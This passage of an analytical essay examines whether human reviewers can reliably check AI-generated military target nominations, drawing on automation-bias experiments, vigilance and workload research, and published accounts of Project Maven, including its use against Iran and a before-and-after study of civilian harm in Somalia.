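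Less is lost if a reviewer can hold a target until someone finds better evidence. In this example the first reviewer would hold 135 targets. If each takes two more hours to resolve, the force needs another 28 reviewers.

### Rare errors and long shifts

A catch rate of 80 percent may be optimistic when only one nomination in twenty is wrong. In visual search experiments, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, people miss a larger share of the items they are looking for when those items are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites miss rates that rise from 10 percent to between 30 and 40 percent when experimenters change only how often the item appears. Its own analysis combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications, most of which made the item present in 2 to 5 percent of cases. People remained about as able to tell whether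 the item was there, but became much more inclined to answer that it was not. Professionals such as radiologists showed no reliable advantage over novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the published average may be too high.

If reviewers of nominations behaved the same way and missed 35 percent, 17 or 18 of the 50 errors would get through instead of 10. Better software would still be worth having, because if it reduced the wrong nominations from 50 to 10 and reviewers then missed 40 percent of them, only 4 would get through. But the reviewers would catch 6 errors a day instead of 40, and a force that assumed they still caught 80 percent of errors would overestimate the protection they provide.

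Boredom may be part of the explanation. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) analysed results from 60 people who searched for a letter T among Ls. The T was present in either 10 or 50 percent of the displays. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when the T was rare. Reading target folders is more varied than looking for letters, so the result probably applies better to people who screen long runs of software detections in satellite images or drone video.

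Attention also fades with time. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of research on this, beginning with the psychologist Norman Mackworth's experiments in 1948. Mackworth found that people watching for occasional signals detected noticeably fewer of them after the first half hour. A half-hour break, or even a telephone call, reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Researchers still disagree about the cause, according to *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026).

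Breaks reduce the usable minutes in the staffing formula. If reviewers alternate between half an hour of checking and half an hour of rest or other work, a 12-hour shift contains 360 usable minutes, and a thousand hour-long reviews take 167 people. Mackworth found that feedback, like breaks, helped prevent the decline over time. But Caruso and colleagues found a stronger tendency to answer "nothing there" in studies that told people after every case whether they had been right, presumably because people kept learning that almost everything was fine.

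### How many machines one person can supervise

Research on drone operators approaches the problem from another side, by estimating how many vehicles one person can look after. The basic formula uses the time a vehicle can run acceptably without attention (neglect time) and the time an operator needs to put it right (interaction time):

vehicles per operator = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

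If a drone can operate alone for nine minutes and then needs three minutes of attention, one person can handle four drones. Cummings and Mitchell add waiting time to the interaction time, because a drone may have to wait while the operator deals with another one or fails to notice the problem. With three minutes of waiting, the number one person can handle drops from four to two and a half.

They tested this with 12 people, each supervising four simulated drones on missions against air defences. Waits in the queue averaged 35 seconds, but waits averaged more than four minutes when the operator had not noticed that a drone needed help. Including the waits reduced the estimated capacity by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the software. One version recommended ways to smooth out busy periods, and its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three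 people used each version, so the percentages are rough. Still, the long unnoticed waits are relevant to target review, because an error that nobody suspects is never queued for checking.

*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) compares nine earlier experiments, in which one person could control between 1 and 12 vehicles. Capacity was about four or five when the operator had to approve the software's proposals. It reached 8 to 12 only in experiments where some functions went ahead unless the operator objected in time, or needed no operator at all. The larger numbers therefore reflect how many decisions the software had taken over, so they don't show that a person can check 12 vehicles as carefully as four.

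*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can. In a US military exercise in 2021, two trained commanders worked in shifts, directing a swarm of ground robots and drones by assigning groups of them tactics such as surveying a building. The commanders' estimated workload reached the overload level in 3.2 percent of 12,181 readings. The same caution applies here, because the robots told hostile fighters from civilians by reading printed tags, so the commanders did not have to make the judgement that takes up most of a target reviewer's time.

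People did worse in a study that required them to notice trouble and step in. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024), 32 people supervised simulated ships. They performed worse with three ships than with one, and with 20 seconds to respond than with 60. A decision-support system helped.

Sudden changes in workload can matter as well as the total. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, asked 34 people in two online studies to spot which colour of drone had vanished from a moving swarm. Adding two or four drones between clips made little difference to accuracy, but adding eight or more lowered it. The task is very different from target review, and the researchers consider it impractical to name one swarm size that a person can always manage.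 Still, the result suggests that a force expecting nominations to surge on the first day of a campaign should not staff for an average day.

### Unequal cases and shared work

Most of these calculations treat targets as alike, but a fuel tank inside a known base might take five minutes to review and a building with both military and civilian tenants two days. Mixing them lengthens the queue even if the total amount of work stays the same, because short cases get stuck behind long ones. Under the formula that Bartolucci and Vivo use, with 11.5 arrivals an hour and reviews that average five minutes, the wait before a review begins is about 58 minutes if every review takes exactly five. It is 115 minutes in the simplest random model, and 230 if the variance of review times is three times as large as in that model.

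Staff can sort the cases and give the easy ones a faster review. This works to the extent that they can recognise an easy case, and the grain store would have looked like one.

Sharing work, by contrast, shortens delays. If two reviewers have separate queues and each receives 11.5 cases an hour, the average delay is two hours per case. If both draw from one queue, the average falls to about an hour, because neither sits idle while the other has a backlog. Pooling adds no capacity, though, and it works this way only if both reviewers can handle every case. If only one of them can read radar images, the radar cases still wait for that person. Bartolucci and Vivo therefore interpret capacity as the time of the scarce specialists, not of the whole team.

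The formulas also leave out conversation between colleagues. Someone at the next desk may remember that the building changed hands, and the team then catches an error that every member would have missed alone. A confident senior officer may also talk a junior analyst out of a sound objection. A reviewer's catch rate isn't fixed either, and may fall once the reviewer has seen the software's answer.

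## What experiments show about people checking AI advice

People who check advice from software can trust it too much or too little. Too much trust, or automation bias, leads to two kinds of error. Someone who acts on wrong advice makes an error of commission, as did an analyst who accepted the software's high confidence in the grain store. Someone who fails to act because the system gave no warning makes an error of omission. That happened with the six-year-old entry if nobody looked into it because no software had flagged it. Too little trust, or algorithm aversion, leads people to reject correct advice. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes disregarded correct data from their own combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner.

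### The West Point experiment

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries who were 25 or younger and had some university education. The public sample did the experiment's task in 2022, and the cadets did the same task in May 2025. The researchers had invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course and offered a tiny amount of course credit.

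Participants judged whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile by comparing their wings, wing tips and tails with a guide. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and with features partly or wholly hidden. After they answered, an adviser recommended "friendly" or "enemy", except in about one round in nine, and they could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether they called the adviser an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether they described it as thoroughly tested or still in training, and whether its advice was right.

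The main comparison covers AI advice in the five easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer. Cadets gave up a correct answer to follow wrong advice in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9 percent), compared with 143 of 1,592 (9.0 percent) for the public.

These percentages make people look more resistant than they were, because the totals appear to include rounds in which the AI was right and could not mislead anyone. If 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, and four-ninths of those came with AI advice, that makes about 524 rounds, close to the reported 516. About half would have carried wrong advice, so the rate when the AI was wrong was roughly 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public. The researchers' regression on the wrong-advice rounds alone, which adjusts for practice scores, experience with AI and other differences, gives 8.3 percent for cadets (95 percent confidence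 interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 percent for the public (15.0 to 21.3). The higher figures are the relevant measure of how often a reviewer goes along with a mistake.

Even they leave out people who were misled when the AI agreed with their wrong first answer. Following the AI required no switch, so those rounds did not count as automation bias. The software did this kind of harm at the grain store, where it added trucks as evidence for a label that staff already believed.

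Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and the public rejected correct advice at similar rates, 44.4 and 45.1 percent, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. This looks doubtful, because the cadets would have rejected correct advice in 229 of roughly 258 rounds, almost nine in ten, although they had got 77 percent of the practice rounds right without help. The count most likely includes everyone who did not switch answers, even people whose first answer already matched the AI's. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. The experiment therefore gives no usable estimate of how often reviewers would reject good nominations.

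### Why the cadets did better

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) treats the result as evidence for training. That is plausible, since West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and they scored almost twice as high as the public on a short AI quiz. But the researchers did not train anyone, and they say they cannot prove training was the cause. In their regression, a person's overall background in AI did not predict errors, which weakens the case that AI education explains the gap.

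Other differences between the cadets and the public could also explain the gap. West Point selects its students, and all of them expect to command soldiers. The public sample came from nine countries and answered three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were also far better at the task. The public got 52 percent of practice rounds right with only two possible answers, so many of them were close to guessing and had little reason to resist advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

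Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". Serving targeting staff might do better than cadets because they know their subject, or worse because they are tired and have hundreds of files to review.

The cadets switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser had supposedly "undergone extensive testing and training" and in 4.6 percent when it was supposedly still in training. They switched about as often for an AI adviser as for a human one. Neither the adviser's testing nor whether it was an AI affected the matched public sample. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' pattern as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Considering an adviser's testing is sensible, but in this experiment it didn't help the cadets judge the advice, because advice was equally likely to be wrong under either description and nobody received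 feedback in the real rounds. A targeting analyst could face the same problem if a developer had tested the software thoroughly on images from a different war.

### A little experience with AI may increase reliance

The public sample came from a larger survey of 9,000 adults, which Horowitz and Kahn (2023) describe in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, a preprint of an article published in 2024. They scored each person's background in AI using a quiz, how much the person had heard about AI, and the person's experience with programming and everyday AI applications. People with the lowest scores switched after AI advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those with middling scores and 16 percent for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp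 of it.

The curve measures reliance on both right and wrong advice, so a lower rate is an improvement only if people mainly stopped following bad advice. Some evidence suggests they did. Among people who had done poorly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about half to nearly 70 percent as their AI background increased. However, the top of the curve is based on few people. Three-quarters of the scores were below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 respondents answered both quiz questions fully correctly.

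A half-day introduction to AI could make military analysts more reliant on it, if the curve also describes how one person changes while learning. Horowitz and Kahn compared different people at one time, so their study cannot show whether individuals change this way. But the possibility is a good reason to test analysts on wrong advice after a course, instead of counting how many attended.

Skill at the task itself also mattered. People who got every practice round right switched their answers after AI advice about 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for people who got none right.

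### Accurate software and difficult checks

Psychologists first studied automation bias in aviation. In a study published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some students a highly reliable but imperfect automated aid for a simulated flight task. When the aid failed, these students did worse than students who had no aid. They missed events it did not announce and followed its wrong instructions even though other instruments, which were always correct, contradicted the aid.

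Skitka, Mosier and colleagues tested two remedies for automation bias in 2000. The first was to add a second person at the controls, but pairs missed unannounced events and followed wrong directions as often as individuals did. This supports the earlier calculation that a second reviewer adds little if both people make the same errors. The second was training about automation bias, which reduced errors of commission (following wrong directions) but did not change errors of omission (missing unannounced events). The West Point experiment measured only errors of commission, so even if training explains the cadets' advantage, it might not help them notice what the software has missed.

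People also tend to over-rely on aids that are nearly always right, because each correct recommendation makes the next check seem less worthwhile. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

This finding makes the low error rates at West Point less reassuring. The advice there was wrong about half the time, and a military would be unlikely to buy a targeting system that inaccurate. An experiment with advice that is right 95% of the time would be closer to the reviewer's situation, and the cadets might do worse in it.

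Lyell and Coiera also pointed to verification complexity, roughly how much a person has to look up and keep in mind to check a piece of advice. The cadets checked an aircraft's identity by comparing three shapes with a guide on the same screen. An analyst checking the grain store would have to trace the label to its original report, look at a month of images and work out what the trucks were carrying. People are more tempted to accept an answer when checking it takes more effort, so the aircraft task probably shows review near its best.

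### Serving personnel on realistic tasks

For *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (2025), Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues recruited 41 active-duty personnel formally trained to find threats on the seabed, and analysed results from 36. The participants searched sonar images in four sessions of up to three hours each, spread over more than 24 hours without sleep. In three of the sessions, software circled possible targets, but it missed some real ones and circled some harmless objects. The researchers kept the error rates secret, but they were similar to those of systems in service.

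The software did not improve detection when people were alert. As they grew tired, detection remained stable, but their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right, and they trusted the software less. Reliable confidence ratings matter because commanders use them to decide what to send to confirm or destroy an object. A targeting staff that passes only doubtful cases to a second reviewer also depends on analysts knowing when they might be wrong, and tired analysts may pass on the wrong cases.

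The experiment did not test whether the software protected the operators from fatigue, because everyone did the unaided session in the morning or early evening of the first day and no one searched without help after a night awake.

The US Air Force has run trials with serving personnel on a different question, which is how AI compares with people in producing options and battle plans. In one trial, software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and offered 30 times as many options as teams of people alone (Henley 2025, *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy*). In the next trial, with American, Canadian and British operators, the best software's battle plans took less than a minute and were 97 percent viable (Henley, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*). People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were viable.

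That is a large advantage in producing plans, and it weakens any argument that staff should always do the work by hand. But neither account gives figures for how often operators caught bad plans. With 97 percent of plans viable, a reviewer would have to find three bad ones in a hundred, and people tend to miss errors that rare. Operators said they came to trust the tools during the trial, and one lieutenant called some outputs "about 80% solutions". Their trust may have been justified, but it does not show that they could tell which plans were bad.

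These trials also touch on language models, which can produce fluent but false statements. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports such errors in the earlier trial and contrasts one official's measured account with the more enthusiastic press release. The team behind the later trial observed none. A more useful test would plant a few plausible false statements in the output and count how many the operators found.

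Officers' stated trust in AI is separate from how they check its advice. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about hypothetical AI systems. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average trust was 0.59 for a moderately precise system and 0.70 for the most precise one. They trusted fully autonomous systems less than those that shared control with people, and their trust fell to 0.47 when a system's use caused the most civilian deaths. These preferences are reasonable, but officers who hold them would still trust the most accurate systems most, and people's checking lapsed with such systems in the older experiments.

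### Time pressure, expertise and explanations

Experiments do not consistently find that people rely more on software advice when they are short of time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, cites one study in which time limits increased reliance and another in which they reduced it, and suggests that the effect depends on the task. The results may differ because a person with little time could either accept advice without checking it or not read it at all.

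The aircraft experiments do not settle the question. Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both a shorter time limit and more hidden features, so the effect of time pressure alone is unclear. The comparison of cadets and the public used only the easier rounds, so it does not show whether the cadets' advantage lasts under greater pressure. Recognising a shape within 7 seconds also has little in common with reviewing a target folder in ten minutes.

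The choice of participants may matter more. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly. These workers had no stake in their tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Experts doing something close to their real work showed much weaker bias or none. This is the best reason to think laboratory results exaggerate the danger of automation bias among professional reviewers.

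How far this applies to targeting is less certain. The survey also found that most of the studies that found automation bias used prediction tasks, which are harder to check than recognition tasks. Working out what a building is used for is closer to prediction than recognising a truck is. Experts can have poor incentives too, if their superiors judge them by how many files they finish.

Designers often propose that software explain its advice so that users can spot mistakes. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. At the grain store, an explanation might have read "ammunition label, heavy vehicles, perimeter fence". That list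 would have accurately described what the software used, but it would probably have made a reader more confident in the wrong answer. An explanation that included the date of the label would have been more useful.

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran workshops in which 12 specialists in psychology and computer science checked a language model's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they worked out where the AI was weak or concentrated on borderline cases. The workshops did not measure how many errors each approach caught. Concentrating on borderline cases could also miss an error like the grain store, which would not have looked borderline.

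### Making a judgment before seeing the advice

A reviewer who sees the software's answer first may look for reasons to agree with it. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026) reports experiments in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same face. Their performance dropped steeply when the AI's answer was wrong. The paper cites two earlier studies in which people were less likely to rely on wrong advice if they made their own decision before seeing the AI's answer. It describes this evidence as preliminary and recommends tests in other fields.

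Having people decide before they see an AI's advice is clearly not enough by itself to stop them from deferring to it when it is wrong. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues ran two simulated drone-strike experiments in which people identified targets and then received random feedback from an AI. Participants' accuracy fell by about 20 percent. The stakes had some influence, since participants were less willing to reverse an identification of someone as a civilian, but many still abandoned their own judgments for random advice. The cadets at West Point also answered before they saw any advice, which may partly explain their low error rate, but the effect can't be measured without a group that saw the advice first.

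People are no more likely to keep a recorded first judgment when the question is one of values. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 US military cadets work with an adviser for three months. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. Each cadet then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. When the adviser recommended the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their answer. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed again. The robot and the person had almost the same influence, although some cadets wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals.

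No choice in that experiment was simply correct, so changing one's mind was not necessarily an error. The experiment also had no group that reconsidered without advice, and everyone heard the two recommendations in the same order. Still, the result is relevant to proportionality, where a commander also weighs lives against other aims. If an adviser can persuade half of a group to change their choice, and then persuade nearly all of those people to change it again, the recommendation a commander hears first, or alone, may affect the decision.

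Hiding the advice for a few minutes may also not help someone who has used the software for months. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) reports experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its characteristic mistakes after the researchers took it away. An analyst who has learned from the software that fences and heavy trucks mean ammunition may reach the same wrong answer without it. To get an independent first judgment, a force may need some reviewers who do not use the software every day.

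### What has support, and what nobody has reproduced

Of the measures a force could adopt now, asking reviewers to record a judgment before they see the advice has the most direct support, and it requires few resources. The evidence comes from small tasks outside the military, and the gain may shrink when the first judgment takes an hour. Training in automation bias has experimental support against errors of commission. The West Point result is consistent with a benefit from training but does not demonstrate one. Telling reviewers how well the software has performed seems worthwhile if the figures come from similar targets, because trained people respond to such information. The case is weaker for explaining the advice to reviewers or adding a second person who looks at the same screen.

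None of these experiments resembles the review that could have saved the grain store. Participants could not ask for another photograph, telephone someone who knew the town or hold a case until the answer came back. They did not review files that earlier staff had already shortened and approved, and no commander was waiting for their list. In the recognition tasks, the researchers knew the right answer, which a targeting staff may never learn.

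Errors of omission are easier to study than this gap suggests. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (2024) used simulated software that drew a box around the letter people were searching for, but the researchers left the letter unmarked in some images. Researchers could do the same with old satellite images and missing warnings about stale records. The method in *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025) is also useful. People classified the same images once without advice and again with it, so the researchers could see whether the advice had improved or worsened each person's answers.

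A realistic test of target review would take more work, mainly because errors should be rare. Suppose a force wanted to know whether analysts catch 80 percent of wrong nominations, rather than 60 percent, when the software's answer is hidden. It would need about 80 wrong nominations in each group to meet the usual statistical standards. If one nomination in twenty is wrong, each group must review 1,600, which would take 20 analysts two working weeks at an hour per nomination. A university would struggle to arrange this, but an armed force could do it in a training exercise, using old cases whose answers it knows.

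## What is known of review in systems already in use

The US military has tested its main targeting platform in exercises for years and has now used it in a large war. It has published mostly about speed and volume in both settings, and much less about how staff checked the software's output.

### From drone video to a targeting platform

Project Maven began as a way to get through drone footage. Its first demonstration cost $120,000 and put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared, according to Lawfare's review of a 2026 book on the project by the journalist Katrina Manson. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, approved the project in April 2017. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that the team sent its first product to the Middle East that December, an algorithm that recognised objects in video from ScanEagle reconnaissance drones.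 Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place.

"Maven" is still the name of the whole programme, including the algorithms that recognise objects. The Maven Smart System is the platform on which staff see the results. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Yellow boxes on the map mark possible targets, and blue boxes mark no-strike zones. A user can select a detected target, compare the available aircraft or other weapons by distance, time and fuel, order the strike and watch its effects without leaving the platform. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said staff used to do this in eight or nine systems and moved detections between them by hand.

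Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded the project, recalled that under the old method staff spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Copying by hand also creates errors. But each transfer gave another person a chance to notice something odd about the case. A single platform removes both the copying errors and these accidental checks. If every reviewer looks at the same combined picture, their opinions are also less independent than before.

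A correct detection may establish little about whether a target is a threat. In 2019, while US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) takes this account from Manson's book. Two of the three men in the vehicle died and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. He told the broadcaster NPR that they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven had found a real vehicle, but the commander had to judge whether the people inside were a threat, in the middle of a raid and with most of the surveillance pointed at the compound.

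### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known figure on Maven's efficiency comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which developed the platform in the Scarlet Dragon exercises. With about 20 people, the corps matched the performance of a 2003 Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000 staff, which many regard as the most efficient in US history. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) bases this comparison on interviews with participants and observation of one development exercise in June 2023.

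The comparison measures output per person. General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps at the time, judged the developers by the efficiency of targeting, and they improved it. The result does not establish that 20 people caught as many wrong targets as 2,000 would have. The exercises began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. Whoever set up those targets knew what they were, and none had passed into civilian use since the records were last updated. The 2003 cell was working in a real war, where some of its staff may have spent their time on questions that do not come up in an exercise.

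The headcount also leaves out the people who worked on the system earlier. Nadibaidze and colleagues note that thousands of people helped label and sort the data for Maven's early algorithms, and Probasco counts at least 21 companies that helped build the platform. Much of the analysis had therefore moved to these earlier stages, where the 20 people in the cell could not easily inspect it.

On the other hand, a small team that works closely with developers may know its tools unusually well. Soldiers in the exercises noticed that an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve it. Reviewers need this kind of competence, which would be harder to maintain among tens of thousands of users.

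Army leaders hope that units using the platform will make 1,000 good decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets. If 20 people shared this work, with one person making each decision, each would have 72 seconds per target. A senior targeting officer quoted in Wikipedia's *Project Maven* estimated that he could decide on 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes. So final decisions were already brief before the software was introduced. Whether either time is enough depends on what other people had checked before the case reached him.

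### What software and staff did in the war against Iran

The platform had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes a senior Pentagon official who put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. Many of these users do work other than reviewing targets, so the total is a poor estimate of the number of reviewers. On 9 March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make the platform a program of record, a formally approved programme with its own place in the budget, by the end of the fiscal year in September.

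US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war that began on 28 February. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before Maven existed. The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* puts it at nearly double the scale of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003. These figures can both be right only if they measure different things. CSIS may be comparing how many targets a staff could process, and The Verge how many the force actually struck.

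The White House says US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war on Iran, including over 2,000 command posts and related sites and 1,500 air-defence targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the White House called all of them legitimate, although US officials have told reporters that American forces hit a school in Minab on the first day. Stanley was still citing the 38-day figure in September.

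That total works out at about 342 targets a day. Under the staffing formula used earlier, 36 reviewers could give each target a one-hour check. A military of that size could surely find 36 people, or several times as many if each target needed an analyst, a lawyer and a planner, so the scale of the campaign does not prove that anyone rushed. But the number was three times higher on the first day, and the average leaves out nominations that staff examined but that were never struck. It also combines fixed sites that staff could have studied for months with launchers that a crew found on the morning of the strike.

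Klare, CSIS and Probasco between them describe roughly this division of work on the platform:

| Task | Software | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Finding objects | Labels possible targets in images and video | Review and confirm the labels |
| Making a list | Lists targets by type, such as radar stations, and ranks them | Choose the criteria |
| Planning the attack | Suggests a unit, munitions and a way to attack | Compare the options and pick one |
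| Approval | Passes the request up the chain of command | Approve or refuse the strike |
| Assessment | Reviews damage reports and produces a new list | Examine the damage |

The evidence for the middle column is better because officials have demonstrated the software in public. The evidence for what the staff do is mainly general assurances. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said that the tools sift data in seconds so that leaders can make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Klare writes that officers "supposedly" review every target before a strike.

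CSIS argues that the platform speeds up decisions without any loss of rigour. That could be true if the hours staff save on gathering data go to analysis, but the evidence CSIS offers is about speed and headcount. CSIS also describes the confirmation of AI labels as "quick and straightforward". That is good for checking whether an object is a truck, but confirming the label doesn't tell the reviewer what the truck is carrying.

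### What language models added

In November 2024, Palantir announced a partnership to bring Claude, Anthropic's language model, to classified networks, and Claude then powered Maven's language functions. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), told Manson that such models can take in thousands of detections, find patterns in them over time, and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions. An anonymous official at the agency credited the models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision, but no method has been published for either figure.

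A model's inferences from many detections are harder to check than a box on an image, which an analyst can compare with what is inside it. If a model's output is that truck movements over six weeks suggest an ammunition network, the analyst has to go back to the underlying detections and consider what else might explain them, which may use up the time the model saved.

The Pentagon has also replaced the model, after a dispute with Anthropic over the company's limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, said in September 2026 that Maven had moved to other suppliers months earlier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better and found Grok far faster. These preferences do not show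 how often each model makes errors that staff fail to notice, which matters most for review. Staff who had learned where Claude tended to go wrong also had to learn the weaknesses of its replacements, during or soon after a major campaign.

### What the accuracy figures can tell a reviewer

Published accuracy figures for Maven's computer vision vary widely. In December 2017, a week into combat trials, the first algorithm reportedly identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Manson's book puts the first generation of models below 30 percent in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 percent. In 2024 Bloomberg reported about 60 percent accuracy for Maven and 84 percent for human analysts, with Maven falling below 30 percent in poor conditions.

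The 2024 numbers are out of date. Already in May 2024, NGA's director, Frank Whitworth, said that the agency's models could "meet or exceed" human performance in detecting, classifying and tracking objects, and CSIS reports that the platform has improved dramatically since. NGA's page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes the software as telling objects from non-objects "with high accuracy". MeriTalk reports that NGA has also accredited one of its Maven models under the agency's own scheme, which uses a standard form to describe each model. No newer percentage comparable with the 2024 ones seems to be public.

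A single accuracy figure would not show whether the software's errors are false detections or missed objects, which is what reviewers most need to know. A press report could call software "60 percent accurate" if 60 of the 100 objects it marked as rocket launchers were launchers, or if it found 60 of the 100 launchers in an area. In the first case, a reviewer can reject the 40 false detections. In the second, the reviewer will not see the 40 missed launchers unless someone searches the images again.

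Better software also changes what a reviewer can contribute. Suppose that a person and a program each decide whether an object is a launcher, and that their errors are independent. If the person is right 84 percent of the time and the program 60 percent, the person is right in about 78 percent of their disagreements. If the program improves to 95 percent, the program is right in about 78 percent of them. A reviewer who only rechecks the same picture would then be wrong more often than right when overruling the program. The reviewer can still be useful by adding information the program did not have, for example by calling someone who knows the town.

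### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi's study, which Airwars published with *The Intercept* in November 2026, is the most direct attempt to find out whether Maven affected civilians. Maven arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia that US special forces used. Its first models had been trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm, has tracked alleged US strikes there since 2007, so Shabibi could compare the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after.

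According to Bot Mutiny's summary, alleged strikes rose from 64 before Maven to 153 afterwards, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. The share of alleged strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

Most of the extra deaths accompanied the extra strikes. At the earlier average of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, 35 more than in the earlier period. The remaining 19 extra deaths reflect a higher average toll per strike. That increase is worrying, but it is based on small numbers. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31, and the difference between those proportions could easily arise by chance.

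US policy also changed at almost the same time. In March 2017 President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, forces needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The Intercept (2020) reported that the change removed this standard in parts of the country. The administration also let more junior commanders approve strikes. Amnesty International, cited by the Mail & Guardian, counted 14 US air strikes in Somalia in 2016, at least 35 in 2017 and at least 47 in 2018. Nearly two-thirds of that rise came in 2017, before Maven could have had much effect.

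The study therefore cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects of looser rules and a faster campaign, and Shabibi says that other factors contributed. The two years "before Maven" also include about nine months under the new rules, which makes the effects harder to separate. It would be cleaner to compare strikes after March 2017 in which Maven helped find the target with those in which it did not, but the Pentagon classifies information about which strikes involved Maven.

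Shabibi concludes, more carefully, that there is no evidence for advocates' claim that Maven reduced harm. The data support this, since harm did not fall, but they do not rule out that it would have risen further without the software. The same difficulty applies to claims that AI makes strikes more precise. The military is best placed to resolve it because it knows which strikes used AI.

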